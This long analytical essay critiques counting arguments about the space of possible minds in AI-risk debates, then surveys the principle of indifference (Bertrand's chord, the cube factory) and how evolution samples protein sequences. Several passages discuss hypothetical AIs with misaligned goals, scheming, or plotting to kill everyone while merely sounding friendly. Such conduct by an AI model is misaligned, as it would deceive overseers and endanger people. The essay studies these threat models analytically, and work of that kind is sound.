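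This means we can't directly infer from the width of mind space that actual AIs are strange. It is less clear that this shows they are close to humans. A thread with almost no volume can still stretch across a room, and stcredzero's few AIs could likewise be far apart. A space with few dimensions can also contain many possibilities, since 40 numbers that each take ten distinguishable values have 10⁴⁰ combinations. To argue that AIs are close to humans, Pope has to rely on the similar learning processes and the human data. Both describe how developers worked in 2023, and developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily. There is very little evidence for the claim about universes like ours, because the only intelligences we have seen are on Earth.

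One commenter on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* argued that a clone of Einstein raised by wolves would have something like a smart wolf's mind. The commenter thought minds depend so heavily on what they learn that the first general AIs will probably be somewhere near human minds. Another commenter replied that a wolf raised by Einsteins would not become an Einstein. The wolf example seems a fair reason to doubt that human text is enough by itself to produce a humanlike mind. But a system that can learn to write like a human has already learned far more from its data than the wolf would from its upbringing.

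Gyges also objects that minds-in-general have no practical importance, because almost all of them have a negligible chance of existing. The nearest thing to drawing one at random would be a large untrained neural network, which outputs noise or nothing. Developers start from human data and existing systems, usually change them in small steps, and can study what they have made. So Gyges wants to ask which minds people can reach from that starting point, much as Dennett did for organisms.

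Gyges doesn't think this makes AI safe. Researchers could badly misjudge how large a step they have taken or how well they understand their current systems, and a system that learned from nothing human would probably have few human values. Gyges concludes that a catastrophe is possible, but that nobody can show it is inevitable by counting possible minds.

### The burden of proof

A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that his 2008 essay never made the inference that Pope and Gyges attack. Its stated "primary moral" is to resist generalizing over all of mind design space. Yudkowsky thinks people go wrong when they imagine themselves in the AI's place, find that they wouldn't do something, and conclude that no mind would. His remedy is to discuss what happens "as a causal result of a mind's particular constituent makeup", and Pope's argument about data and learning processes does roughly that.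 Gyges partly accepts this defence, granting that the essay doesn't explicitly say that anyone will draw from the space at random.

On this reading, the map puts the burden of proof on people who predict human-like minds. Someone who expects an AI to feel gratitude towards its makers has to explain what in its design or training would produce it. The fact that every normal person feels gratitude isn't enough, because all of those people are within the dot that represents human minds.

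This is good advice, but saying that the AI will *not* feel gratitude is also a prediction. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, written six months after the map, Yudkowsky argues that this prediction needs much less support than the prediction that it will. He begins with a man who told a reporter that his chance of winning the lottery was fifty-fifty, since he would either win or not. Telling him that he won't win only corrects the excessive attention he gives to one combination out of millions, though it may sound like a bold forecast. Yudkowsky calls such a statement an antiprediction, and gives as another example the claim that if we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humour.

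Counting combinations gives the odds in a lottery because the machine makes every combination equally likely. Nobody has described a process that does the same for possible minds, so the statement about aliens depends on something like the principle of indifference.

It also leaves out the evidence from our own sense of humour. Carl Shulman replied in the comments that traits useful to many kinds of mind will be common, and that humans will probably have a good portion of the common traits. Our sense of humour is therefore some reason to expect humour in other minds. Shulman's example was rhyme, which looks like a human oddity but makes a poem easier to remember for any creature in which one word brings similar-sounding words to mind. Another commenter answered that a solitary mind would have no use for humour, and that there are probably many other ways to solve the problems that humour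 solves. Both arguments concern what humour is for, which is a much better basis for forecasts about aliens than the size of mind space.

People who predict human-like minds can also meet the burden of proof, at least partly. Pope's point about human text is a reason to expect some human-like traits in AIs that learn from it. Appealing again to the size of the design space doesn't answer his point, but an argument that training on human text produces only a superficial resemblance to humans might.

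### Later claims about likelihood

Some later texts from Yudkowsky and MIRI make claims only about what is possible. *Mind design space is wide*, an article on the now-defunct explanation site Arbital, says that a claim about all possible AIs is "much more dubious" than a claim about at least one. Gyges quotes a related page that repeats the argument about chances with a million bits instead of a trillion. The resulting number has about 301,000 zeros instead of 301 billion, which doesn't seem to make the argument stronger or weaker. A MIRI paper assumes that someone chooses the design, since it describes the task as picking a friendly AI out of an "enormous design space".

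Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible. He suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want, and none of them uses the size of the space of possible minds. Competent designers may give it the goal they intended. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may keep human motives. And most goals give an agent some of the same intermediate aims, such as surviving long enough to achieve its goal.

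Bostrom claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Pope disagrees in the case of deep learning, arguing that success in giving a model a tendency roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it. People have written a great deal that demonstrates human values and almost nothing that demonstrates a sole goal of counting sand. Bostrom's claim is plausible for an AI whose programmers write its goal down directly, because simple goals take fewer words to state. Pope's seems more plausible for an AI that learns its goals from examples.

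MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* moves from the size of the space of possible minds to a claim about likelihood in a single sentence. It says that human minds are a tiny dot in that space and that "very different kinds of minds are unlikely to share" the complex motivations unique to humans and other mammals. The second claim is almost true by definition, since minds that had all those motivations wouldn't be very different from ours. But the sentence doesn't establish that the AIs people actually build will be very different kinds of minds.

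Gyges puts more weight on a 2013 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we see as worthwhile. (A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.) Gyges takes this as nearly conclusive evidence that the case for AI doom relies on random draws. But Yudkowsky's sentence is a reasonable conditional about what would happen if the utility function were random, just as Dennett describes what would happen to a visitor who landed in the Library of Babel at random. Using it as a forecast requires the further assumption that training resembles a random draw in the relevant respect.

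The boldest statement is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, in 2025. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers trained it. This is a claim about likelihood. People call all sorts of things vanishingly unlikely, and a good enough theory of training could justify the phrase without counting anything. Gyges therefore goes too far in arguing that such wording makes sense only as a comparison between the sizes of two spaces.

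The book also makes an argument about training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) describes it as an analogy with evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict in advance. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think the analogy is poor because evolution can adjust only the genome, while neural network training adjusts every connection that determines behaviour. This dispute is about how training works rather than the size of the design space.

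The critics also quote a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares do argue by counting goals. It says most possible goals related to playing a friendly role lead to bad results when an AI pursues them hard. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could lead someone to share cookies, and perhaps most of them are not generous, but they argue that nobody should suspect a plot to poison the staff without specific evidence.

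The example is a good reply to an argument from the bare count, but it is less reassuring about AI, because we trust the coworker after long experience with coworkers and people generally. Barnett and colleagues answer that we have experience with AIs too. Millions of people use them every day in situations that weren't in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, since developers kept training the AIs until they sounded friendly. A closer comparison might be an office that had dismissed every previous employee who failed to bring cookies. The cookies would then be weaker evidence of the coworker's generosity, though it would still be odd to suspect poison.

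## Why a count does not fix a probability

Predictions based on counting possible minds, such as Yudkowsky's prediction that aliens won't have a sense of humour, usually rely on the principle of indifference. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921. In his version, if we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives, each is equally probable relative to what we know.

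Norton's *Problems for Probability* explains that the principle of indifference gets much of its appeal from games of chance. We give each face of a die a probability of 1/6 because the die is a cube and somebody rolls it vigorously. These are physical reasons to expect the faces to come up equally often. The principle leaves out these physical reasons and relies only on our having no reason to favour one face.

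### Dividing up the possibilities

Keynes warned that his rule could lead to contradictions, and gave the example of a book we haven't seen. We have no reason to think its cover is red rather than not red, so the rule gives red a probability of 1/2. It also gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. The three add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

Even if we divide the possibilities as finely as we can, they may not be equally probable. Two coins can show no heads, one head or two heads, so equal weights give each of these three cases a probability of 1/3. But one head can come about in two ways, so a finer division has four cases with a probability of 1/4 each. Those weights are right for two fair tosses. Norton points out that they may be wrong for two coins in a collector's display, since the collector probably wants to show both sides.

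Physics has cases where the finer division gives the wrong answer. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If we treat the particles as distinguishable, there are four equally likely arrangements, and the particles share a state half the time. But photons behave as if there were only three equally likely arrangements, so they share a state two thirds of the time. Electrons never share a state, which leaves one arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody could have worked out which count applies to which particle without observation.

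A fine division can also involve a strong assumption. We can give equal weight to each of the eight three-digit binary strings, or to each of the four possible numbers of 1s. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred the second kind of measure because it allows learning from experience. Suppose a long string starts with N 1s. If all strings have equal weight, the probability that the next digit is 1 is still 1/2, even after a million 1s. If all numbers of 1s have equal weight, it is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 2/3 after a single 1 and 99% after 98. Equal weight on strings, though it looks neutral, therefore amounts to certainty that earlier digits give no information about later ones.

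Sometimes two divisions seem equally good. Norton describes a diamond-shaped board with 13 squares, whose rows and columns both have sizes 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. If we are indifferent between the five rows, the top square has a probability of 1/5, and so does the bottom square. Both are in the middle column, which therefore has a probability of at least 2/5. But if we are indifferent between the five columns, the middle column has a probability of 1/5. One could avoid the conflict by giving each square a probability of 1/13, but the principle of indifference doesn't determine whether to be indifferent between squares, rows or columns.

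### The cube factory

Continuous quantities have no finest division to use as a default. The encyclopedia entry adapts an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot?

The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot depends on which quantity we are indifferent about. If we are indifferent about the length of the side, the probability is 1/2. But we could equally well describe the factory as making cubes whose faces have an area of up to one square foot. A cube with a half-foot side has a face of 1/4 square foot, so indifference about area gives 1/4. Its volume is 1/8 cubic foot, so indifference about volume gives 1/8.

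Spreading probability evenly over a cube's side length differs from spreading it evenly over the cube's volume because equal steps in length are not equal steps in volume. Increasing the side from 0.1 to 0.2 feet adds 0.007 cubic feet, while increasing it from 0.9 to 1 foot adds 0.271. Spreading probability evenly over volume therefore puts far more of it on the longer sides.

The general rule uses a density, which is the amount of probability per unit of a quantity. If x has density f(x), and y is a smooth quantity that always rises or always falls as x does, then the density of y is

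f(x) × |dx/dy|.

Suppose a cube has side s between 0 and 1 and volume v = s³. A uniform distribution over volume has density 1 in v, so its density in s is dv/ds = 3s². Integrating this from s = 0 to s = 1/2 gives a probability of 1/8 that the side is at most 1/2. A uniform distribution over sᵏ, for any positive k, gives this event a probability of (1/2)ᵏ. That is about one in a thousand for k = 10 and over 99% for k = 0.01, and we can get any probability between 0 and 1 by choosing k. Switching from feet to inches doesn't change the probability, because the derivative of one measurement with respect to the other is constant.

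The disagreement can get much worse in spaces with many dimensions. Suppose we want the probability that a point in a ball lies within half the radius of the centre. Treating all distances from the centre as equally likely gives 1/2 in any number of dimensions. Treating equal volumes as equally likely gives 1/4 for a flat disc, 1/8 for an ordinary ball and (1/2)ᵈ in d dimensions, which is about one in 10³⁰¹ when d is 1,000. So if two people both claim to know nothing about where the point is, one could give it an even chance of being in that region and the other practically no chance.

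### A random chord

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle). How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side if its midpoint is closer than that. Bertrand considered three ways to pick a chord:

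- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, its corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side if the second point is on the far arc, so the probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The point is in the inner half of the radius with probability 1/2.
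- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has its midpoint there. The smaller circle within half a radius of the centre has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand thought that none of these answers was right or wrong, because "the question is badly posed". Shackel argues in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that there are exactly two ways to escape the paradox. We can split the question into several that each have an answer, or show that it was a single, well-posed question.

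The physicist Edwin Jaynes took the second route in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). He agreed that indifference between events is dangerous, because we have poor intuitions about which events are equally possible, and proposed indifference between problems instead. Bertrand didn't say how large the circle is, where it is, or which way the observer is facing. Jaynes reasoned that if the question has an answer, the answer can't depend on any of these.

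Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor, so that each straw crossing the circle forms a chord. The observer's direction shouldn't matter, so a chord's probability density can depend only on how far its midpoint is from the centre. The circle's size shouldn't matter either, so the same rule has to hold for a smaller circle with the same centre. This leaves only rules under which the midpoint falls within a fraction t of the radius with probability t^q, for some positive number q. Bertrand's second method has q = 1 and his third has q = 2, while his first doesn't have this form. Jaynes then moved the circle slightly and required the same rule to hold for the straws that cross it in its new position. Only q = 1 meets this requirement, so the answer to Bertrand's question is 1/2.

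Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle. The lengths of 128 chords fitted the prediction very closely. Jaynes explained that straws following any other rule would give different results for circles in different places, and a person who can barely hit the circle doesn't have the skill to produce those differences.

This impressive result is about tossing straws. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same three symmetries can support Bertrand's other answers. Suppose we throw a dart with a straw attached, and turn the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. Moving the circle then changes the chord but not its midpoint, whereas with Jaynes's straws it changes the midpoint but not the line. Requiring that position not matter then leads to q = 2 and a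 probability of 1/4. A procedure with a spinning needle, which picks a point on the circle and then a direction from it, leads to 1/3.

Drory also balanced a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall, a procedure that picks chords as directly as Jaynes's does. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer than a side of the triangle. That is 33.9%, close to the predicted 1/3. With 363 chords, a typical chance error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the result is clearly incompatible with 1/2.

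Drory concludes that symmetry arguments help us calculate probabilities once we have specified how someone picks the chord, but don't determine how to pick it. This seems right, and it explains why Jaynes's prediction worked. Jaynes conceded that he didn't see how to apply his method to some problems. In one of them, a mixture is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. Treating all possible proportions of wine as equally likely gives 1/2, while treating all possible ratios of water to wine as equally likely gives 1/3. This problem has no circle to move or turn. Design spaces are usually more like the wine problem, since nobody has proposed a set of changes that turns every mind or organism into an equivalent one.

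Stating the principle of indifference more formally doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, formulates it rigorously within a system of logic, and any answer to Bertrand's question from 0 to 1 is consistent with that formulation.

### Infinite spaces

The principle of indifference also has a problem when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose we give every positive whole number the same probability p. If p is greater than 0, the total is infinite, and if p is 0, the total is 0. Kolmogorov's full axioms include countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of separate outcomes is the sum of their probabilities. Under this rule, the positive whole numbers can't all have the same probability, because the total must be 1. We can drop the rule, as some theorists do, or use unequal probabilities such as 1/2, 1/4,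 1/8 and so on. But many unequal sequences add up to 1, and the principle gives no basis for choosing one.

It may still seem obvious that half of all whole numbers are even. What this usually means is that, as we go through the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the share of even numbers gets closer and closer to 1/2. But we could also list two odd numbers for each even one:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

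Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers now approaches 1/3. Listing the same numbers in other orders can make the share approach any value from 0 to 1, so it depends on the order we choose.

The set of all computer programs of any length has the same problem. Setting a limit, as Yudkowsky did with a trillion bits, makes the set finite and a uniform probability possible. But more than half of all strings of up to L bits have exactly L bits, and about 99.9% are within ten bits of the limit. So a statement about "most" programs is a statement about programs of nearly the maximum length, which depends on where somebody set the limit.

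Mathematicians also use "almost all" in more than one sense. In the sense based on length, almost all real numbers have a property if we can cover the exceptions with intervals whose total length is as small as we like. In the topological sense, the exceptions must form a *meagre* set, roughly the union of a sequence of sets that are each full of gaps at every scale.

The two senses can give opposite answers. A Liouville number, named after the French mathematician Joseph Liouville, is an irrational number that fractions approximate very closely. For every n, some fraction p/q with q at least 2 is less than 1/qⁿ away from it. We can therefore cover all the Liouville numbers between 0 and 1 with intervals that extend 1/qⁿ on either side of each fraction p/q from 0 to 1. The lengths of these intervals add up to about 0.006 for n = 10 and less than 10⁻²⁹ for n = 100. This sum approaches zero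 as n grows, so the Liouville numbers have a total length of zero.

But for each n, the intervals also surround every fraction, so every stretch of the line, however short, overlaps some of them. The numbers they miss therefore form a set with gaps in every stretch of the line. If we collect the numbers missed for n = 1, n = 2 and so on, and add the fractions, we get a meagre set that contains every number that isn't a Liouville number. So almost all real numbers are Liouville numbers in the topological sense, but almost none are in the sense of length, and a point drawn uniformly from an interval has zero probability of being one. The topological sense describes how the numbers are spread along the line, not how often a process will produce them.

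### The constants of nature

Fine-tuning arguments in the philosophy of religion are about a design space of universes. Physical laws contain constants, such as the strength of gravity, and life as we know it seems to need some of these to fall within a narrow range. Proponents infer from this that a designer chose the constants, or that there are many universes with different ones.

Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup objected in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2001) that the probabilities in this argument can't be normalized, meaning they can't add up to 1. If a constant could have any positive value, and equal ranges get equal probability, the total is infinite or zero, just as with the whole numbers. If we instead give the life-permitting range a probability of zero because it is a finite part of an infinite line, a range a billion times wider also gets zero. The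 narrowness of the range, which made the argument seem striking, would then no longer matter.

The philosopher Robin Collins replied that we should compare the life-permitting values only with those for which we can tell whether life would be possible. This range is finite, so a uniform probability exists and narrowness matters again. This solves the normalization problem but brings back the cube factory problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that life needs a constant between half and twice its actual value, and that we can judge values from a millionth of the actual value to a million times it. Life has a chance of about 1.5 in a million if we spread probability evenly over the constant, but about 5% if we spread it evenly over the constant's logarithm, which treats each doubling alike. To choose between these distributions, we would need to know something about how universes get their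 constants, if anything produces them.

### Using what explains what

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), the philosopher Michael Huemer proposed that when two descriptions conflict, we should apply indifference to the more basic one, meaning the one that helps to explain the other.

A car drives 100 miles at a constant speed between 50 and 100 miles an hour, so the trip takes between one and two hours. Indifference about speed treats every speed in that range as equally likely, which gives a probability of 1/2 that the car went at 75 or less. Indifference about time gives 2/3. Huemer's rule favours 1/2 because the car's speed explains when it arrives.

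This is clearly better than treating every description alike, and it fits the cube factory too. Length is basic if the machine cuts each cube to a set length, and volume is basic if it pours an amount of metal into a mould that adjusts to fit. But we have to know how the machine works to apply the rule. Likewise, if the driver had decided when to arrive and chosen the speed to fit, the time would explain the speed instead of the speed explaining the time.

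Huemer's rule also leaves open how far back to trace an explanation. A DNA sequence helps to explain an organism, so under the rule we count sequences rather than types of organism. But the parents' sequences and the process of mutation explain the new sequence, and tracing the explanation back soon turns into a study of how evolution works. Even after we find the basic quantity, we need a scale for it. If each click of a machine's length dial makes the cube 10% longer, equal weight on clicks isn't equal weight on inches. The rule is most useful when we already know a fair amount about the process, which is also when we depend least on indifference.

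### A prior as an assumption

Subjective Bayesians treat a probability as a person's degree of confidence. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering some evidence, and subjective Bayesians use Bayes's theorem to update it, but they don't look for a correct prior to start from. Frank Ramsey, who developed an influential version of this view in 1926, said he couldn't perceive the objective relations of probability that Keynes believed in. A subjective Bayesian can treat all possible lengths of a cube as equally likely, but has to admit that this is an assumption and that ignorance didn't require it.

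Different priors often matter little once evidence comes in. Suppose one person starts with indifference about length and another with indifference about volume. The first gives a 50% probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot, and the second gives 12.5%. If they then get evidence that is 100 times as likely for a cube that small as for a larger one, their probabilities rise to 99% and 93%.

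In enormous spaces, this comfort can disappear. The two people who disagreed about the thousand-dimensional ball started with probabilities of 1/2 and one in 10³⁰¹. The same evidence would leave the second person at about one in 10²⁹⁹. To reach even odds, that person would need evidence as strong as correctly calling a thousand coin tosses in advance. Evidence that both of them expected equally would change nothing. A prior based on a count of designs can therefore outweigh almost any evidence, so it matters a great deal whether the person who holds it has a reason for it.

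Some critics would rather not assign a single number. The encyclopedia entry mentions imprecise probabilities, which can range from 0 to 1 in a state of complete ignorance. Norton goes further and argues that ignorance isn't a probability at all. If we know nothing about the two coins, we have as much support for one head as for heads on the first coin and tails on the second, even though that is only one of the two ways to get one head. The two probabilities could be equal only if the other way, tails on the first and heads on the second, had a probability of zero.

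These views avoid the contradictions, but someone who is ignorant in this sense learns nothing from evidence that is strong but inconclusive. If they start with every prior strictly between 0 and 1 and update each one on the same evidence, they again have every value between 0 and 1, unless the evidence rules something out completely. People who have to act on a forecast usually need to assume something more.

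### Bertrand's chord and the goals of AI

On 22 May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied Bertrand's puzzle to forecasts about superintelligent AI. It criticizes the argument that such an AI will probably have goals incompatible with our survival because so few possible goals are compatible with it. Belrose and Pope had already objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a similar argument about scheming misuses the principle of indifference.

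The post compares counting goals to looking at a map. On a Mercator projection, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, because the projection stretches areas near the poles. Describing complicated future minds only by their goals is also a projection, and it may make some kinds of mind look more common than they are. The author concludes that "random" has no meaning until we know something about the sampling process, and is equally sceptical of confident optimism. In the comments, the author accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, which gets weaker the less they have to do with how developers train AI.

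One commenter objected that this was an argument against assigning probabilities to any new situation, so it wasn't specific to counting arguments. Another asked whether we should then give even odds that a superintelligence will spend its time building anime cat-girls. The author answered that we shouldn't, because deep ignorance doesn't justify 50% any more than it justifies any other number.

The second commenter replied with a bet in which you win a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does, assuming you will be around to collect or pay either way. Nearly anyone would accept, and the commenter took this to show that they have a probability in mind. But accepting makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion, so it is as compatible with a very wide range of probabilities as with a precise one.

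The objection about new situations has some force against the post's strongest wording. We often make sensible forecasts about things that have never happened. If someone hides a prize behind one of three doors and lets us pick, a 1/3 chance of finding it is reasonable even if we have never seen these doors. Bertrand's puzzle doesn't undermine this estimate, because nobody has a rival description of the doors that seems equally natural. In a reply, the author retreated to the more modest claim that Bayesian reasoning doesn't determine where priors should come from, and that counting is a poor source for them. This claim leaves room for priors about new situations, provided we can defend them by comparison with processes we understand.

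The same commenter had a better objection, which was that even if there is no single correct way to describe the space of goals, friendly goals take up a tiny share on almost any description that doesn't build in a lot of specific information. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", which is a fair reply if the commenter means only that such descriptions are numerous. It would not be a fair reply to someone who had shown that a conclusion holds for every measure we have reason to take seriously.

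The author also replied that a process can usually produce something that makes up only a tiny share of the possibilities. The author expects only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse to produce animals with legs, yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. The example is a guess, since nobody has counted these sequences, and it doesn't show that training favours friendly goals as strongly as evolution favours legs. The author admits to not knowing how hard it is to create a process that favours friendly goals that strongly.

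The two disagreed less than they seemed to. To illustrate their view, the commenter made up a chance of one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ that a random superintelligent neural network would be friendly. The commenter raised this to about 20% for a network that had first learned from ordinary training data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter thus raised the original figure by a factor of more than 10⁹⁹⁹⁸ because of beliefs about training, and agreed that "almost all the work" lies in finding out what training does.

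## How evolution samples genetic sequences

Biologists know a good deal about how evolution samples genetic sequences. They can measure mutation rates, and for short RNA molecules they can calculate the effect of every possible mutation. This makes evolution the best case for comparing arguments based on the size of a design space with what the sampling process does.

The argument also appeared in biology in 1969, when Frank Salisbury published *Natural Selection and the Complexity of the Gene* in *Nature*. He calculated that there are far more possible chains of amino acids than there could ever have been proteins on Earth. He inferred that mutation would practically never produce a working protein, which would leave natural selection with nothing to select. If each gene is as unique as it appears, he wrote, "it is too unique to come into being by chance mutations".

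Salisbury was right about the size of the space. Proteins use 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. Miller (2025), in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, estimates that about 10³⁸ different gene variants could have existed in Earth's history. Even if each had coded for a different protein of this length, evolution would have sampled only one in 10⁹² of the possible sequences.

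### From WORD to GENE

Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, replied to Salisbury with a word game that he had already described in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962). The player changes one letter at a time, and every step has to be a word:

WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE

The words stand for working proteins and the letter changes for mutations. A lineage can rarely pass through a protein that doesn't work, because selection usually removes it before a second mutation can repair it. But the lineage only needs to find a working protein one mutation away from the one it already has, rather than search all possible sequences.

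Maynard Smith considered the N sequences that are one mutation away from a protein, and the fraction f of them that work at least as well in some environment. He argued that if f × N is greater than 1, working proteins form a network that evolution can travel along. A chain of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single substitutions, but the genetic code allows only about 1,000 of them in one step, so f has to be above roughly one in a thousand. This threshold applies only to nearby sequences, and Maynard Smith thought the fraction of all sequences that work was probably much lower.

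A working protein can tolerate many single substitutions even when only a tiny share of all possible sequences work. Suppose 50 positions in a chain of 100 each need one particular amino acid, and the other 50 can have any. Then only one sequence in 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, works. Yet half of all single substitutions in a working sequence leave the protein working, and any working sequence can turn into any other through at most 50 single substitutions, with every intermediate sequence also working.

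The condition is only a rule of thumb. Three proteins could each be one change from the other two, which makes f × N equal to 2, and still be cut off from every other working protein. Some paths can also be much harder to follow than others. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* models populations that evolve on the network of four-letter words. The path from WORD to GENE runs through the network's well-connected core and is easy to follow. Another path, OPUS, ONUS, ANUS, ANTS, ARTS, lies on a narrow ridge that a population can hardly cross.

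Maynard Smith acknowledged two limits of his reply. First, he assumed that proteins had evolved by mutation, selection and chance, and deduced that the network must exist for this to be possible, although he could point to growing evidence that many substitutions make little or no difference to how a protein works. (Biologists have since found more direct support. According to *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap*, paths of working proteins can link proteins whose sequences have little in common, but there are still few tools for mapping the whole network.) The second limit was the origin of life. The first proteins had no working neighbours to evolve from, so it is difficult to see how they arose if hardly any sequences have even slight activity.

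### Measuring the working fraction

In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 trillion proteins, each a random chain of 80 amino acids attached to the RNA that encoded it. They looked for proteins that bind ATP, a small molecule that cells use to carry energy. Because each protein was attached to its RNA, they could copy the ones that bound ATP and repeat the test. After eight rounds, 6.2% of the mixture bound ATP, according to *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001).

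The experiment produced four new ATP-binding proteins, apparently unrelated to one another or to any known protein. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ binds ATP. Brem warns that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to bind it, so proteins that can bind ATP unaided may be rarer.

Douglas Axe worked in the opposite direction in 2004, by damaging a working enzyme that lets bacteria survive penicillin. He studied a part of it that is 153 amino acids long. The Panda's Thumb's *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), a critical article on a blog that defends evolution, explains that Axe first made a weakened version of the enzyme. He then randomized four groups of ten amino acids, one group at a time, while roughly preserving the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling ones, and counted how many variants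 still let bacteria grow on a low dose of the antibiotic. About three variants in 10,000 worked in two of the groups, about one in 100,000 in another, and none that he tested in the last.

These results give an average chance of 38% that a substitution at any one position is tolerable. For all 153 positions, the chance is 0.38¹⁵³, or about one in 10⁶⁴. Axe then allowed for the rarity of suitable water-attracting patterns and for other folded shapes that might do the same job. He finally estimated that as few as one sequence in 10⁷⁷ performs a given function with any fold of this size.

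Such a long multiplication is very sensitive to its starting figure: with a tolerance of 50% instead of 38%, the first result would be one in 10⁴⁶ instead of one in 10⁶⁴. The Panda's Thumb objects that Axe chose a version of the enzyme that mutations could easily break, so the tolerance he measured may be far below that of a normal enzyme. Axe chose it because a sturdy natural enzyme can absorb a lot of damage, which would hide the minimum an enzyme needs to work. But his figure then describes the sequences around one fragile enzyme, and advocates of intelligent design have quoted it as a fact about proteins in general.

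The estimates from the two experiments differ by a factor of 10⁶⁶, but they are compatible because the target regions are different. Binding ATP is much easier than breaking down an antibiotic. Estimates from experiments like Axe's also vary enormously. The Panda's Thumb cites one in 10²⁴ for an enzyme with 93 amino acids and one in 10⁶³ for a protein with 92 that switches genes off. Miller, who works at the same institute as Axe, now separates simple tasks such as binding from those that need precise shapes or coordinated movements, and concludes that sequences for the demanding tasks are often exceedingly rare. This seems likely, and it means that the fraction of proteins that work is defined only for a specified task.

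Neither figure is the chance that evolution finds a working protein. Keefe and Szostak's figure comes closest for the origin of life, where something like a random draw may have happened. Fractions of this size are no obstacle there. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, published in 2026, estimates that about one random RNA molecule in 10¹² or 10¹³ can act as a particular RNA enzyme. Laboratory searches start with about 10¹⁵ molecules, so between 100 and 1,000 of them should work.

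Once life exists, new genes mostly arise from copies of old ones, so the fraction of all possible sequences that work has little to do with their chances. If every position had Axe's 38% tolerance, replacing all 153 amino acids at once would take about 10⁶⁴ attempts to get a working protein. Replacing them one at a time, and keeping only the replacements that work, would take about 400. The second calculation is too optimistic, because some positions can hardly change at all and, as Miller stresses, a protein tolerates fewer new mutations after it has accumulated damage. It also covers only changes that preserve a protein's existing function, and doesn't explain how a protein gets a new one. But both numbers come from the same measurement, so the difference between them is entirely due to the sampling process.

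Miller's method treats functional sequences as effectively absent wherever they are too rare for an "unbiased search" to find. He says estimates of rarity can be used to work out how much bias the space would need for paths between different proteins to exist. This is a reasonable use of the estimates, but the actual amount of bias still has to be measured.

### Common forms arrive first

Even without selection, random mutation is biased towards forms that many different sequences produce. A genotype is a genetic sequence, and a phenotype is the form or behaviour it produces. Mutations change the genotype, and selection acts on the phenotype. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that connects the two.

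The best-studied example is RNA, whose chains fold when some of their letters pair with others. Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, report the full count for chains of 20 letters: about 10¹² sequences but only 11,218 folded shapes, plus the unfolded chain. The number of sequences per shape varies by more than ten orders of magnitude, and the most common 5% of shapes account for 58% of the sequences.

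This gives two natural uniform measures, one that weights all sequences equally and one that weights all shapes equally. Dingle and colleagues compared both with RNA from living things, for lengths from 20 to 126 letters. They couldn't list all the longer sequences, because there are so many that one copy of every 126-letter chain would weigh more than the observable universe. Instead, they drew sequences at random, predicted how each would fold with standard software, and estimated how many other sequences share its shape.

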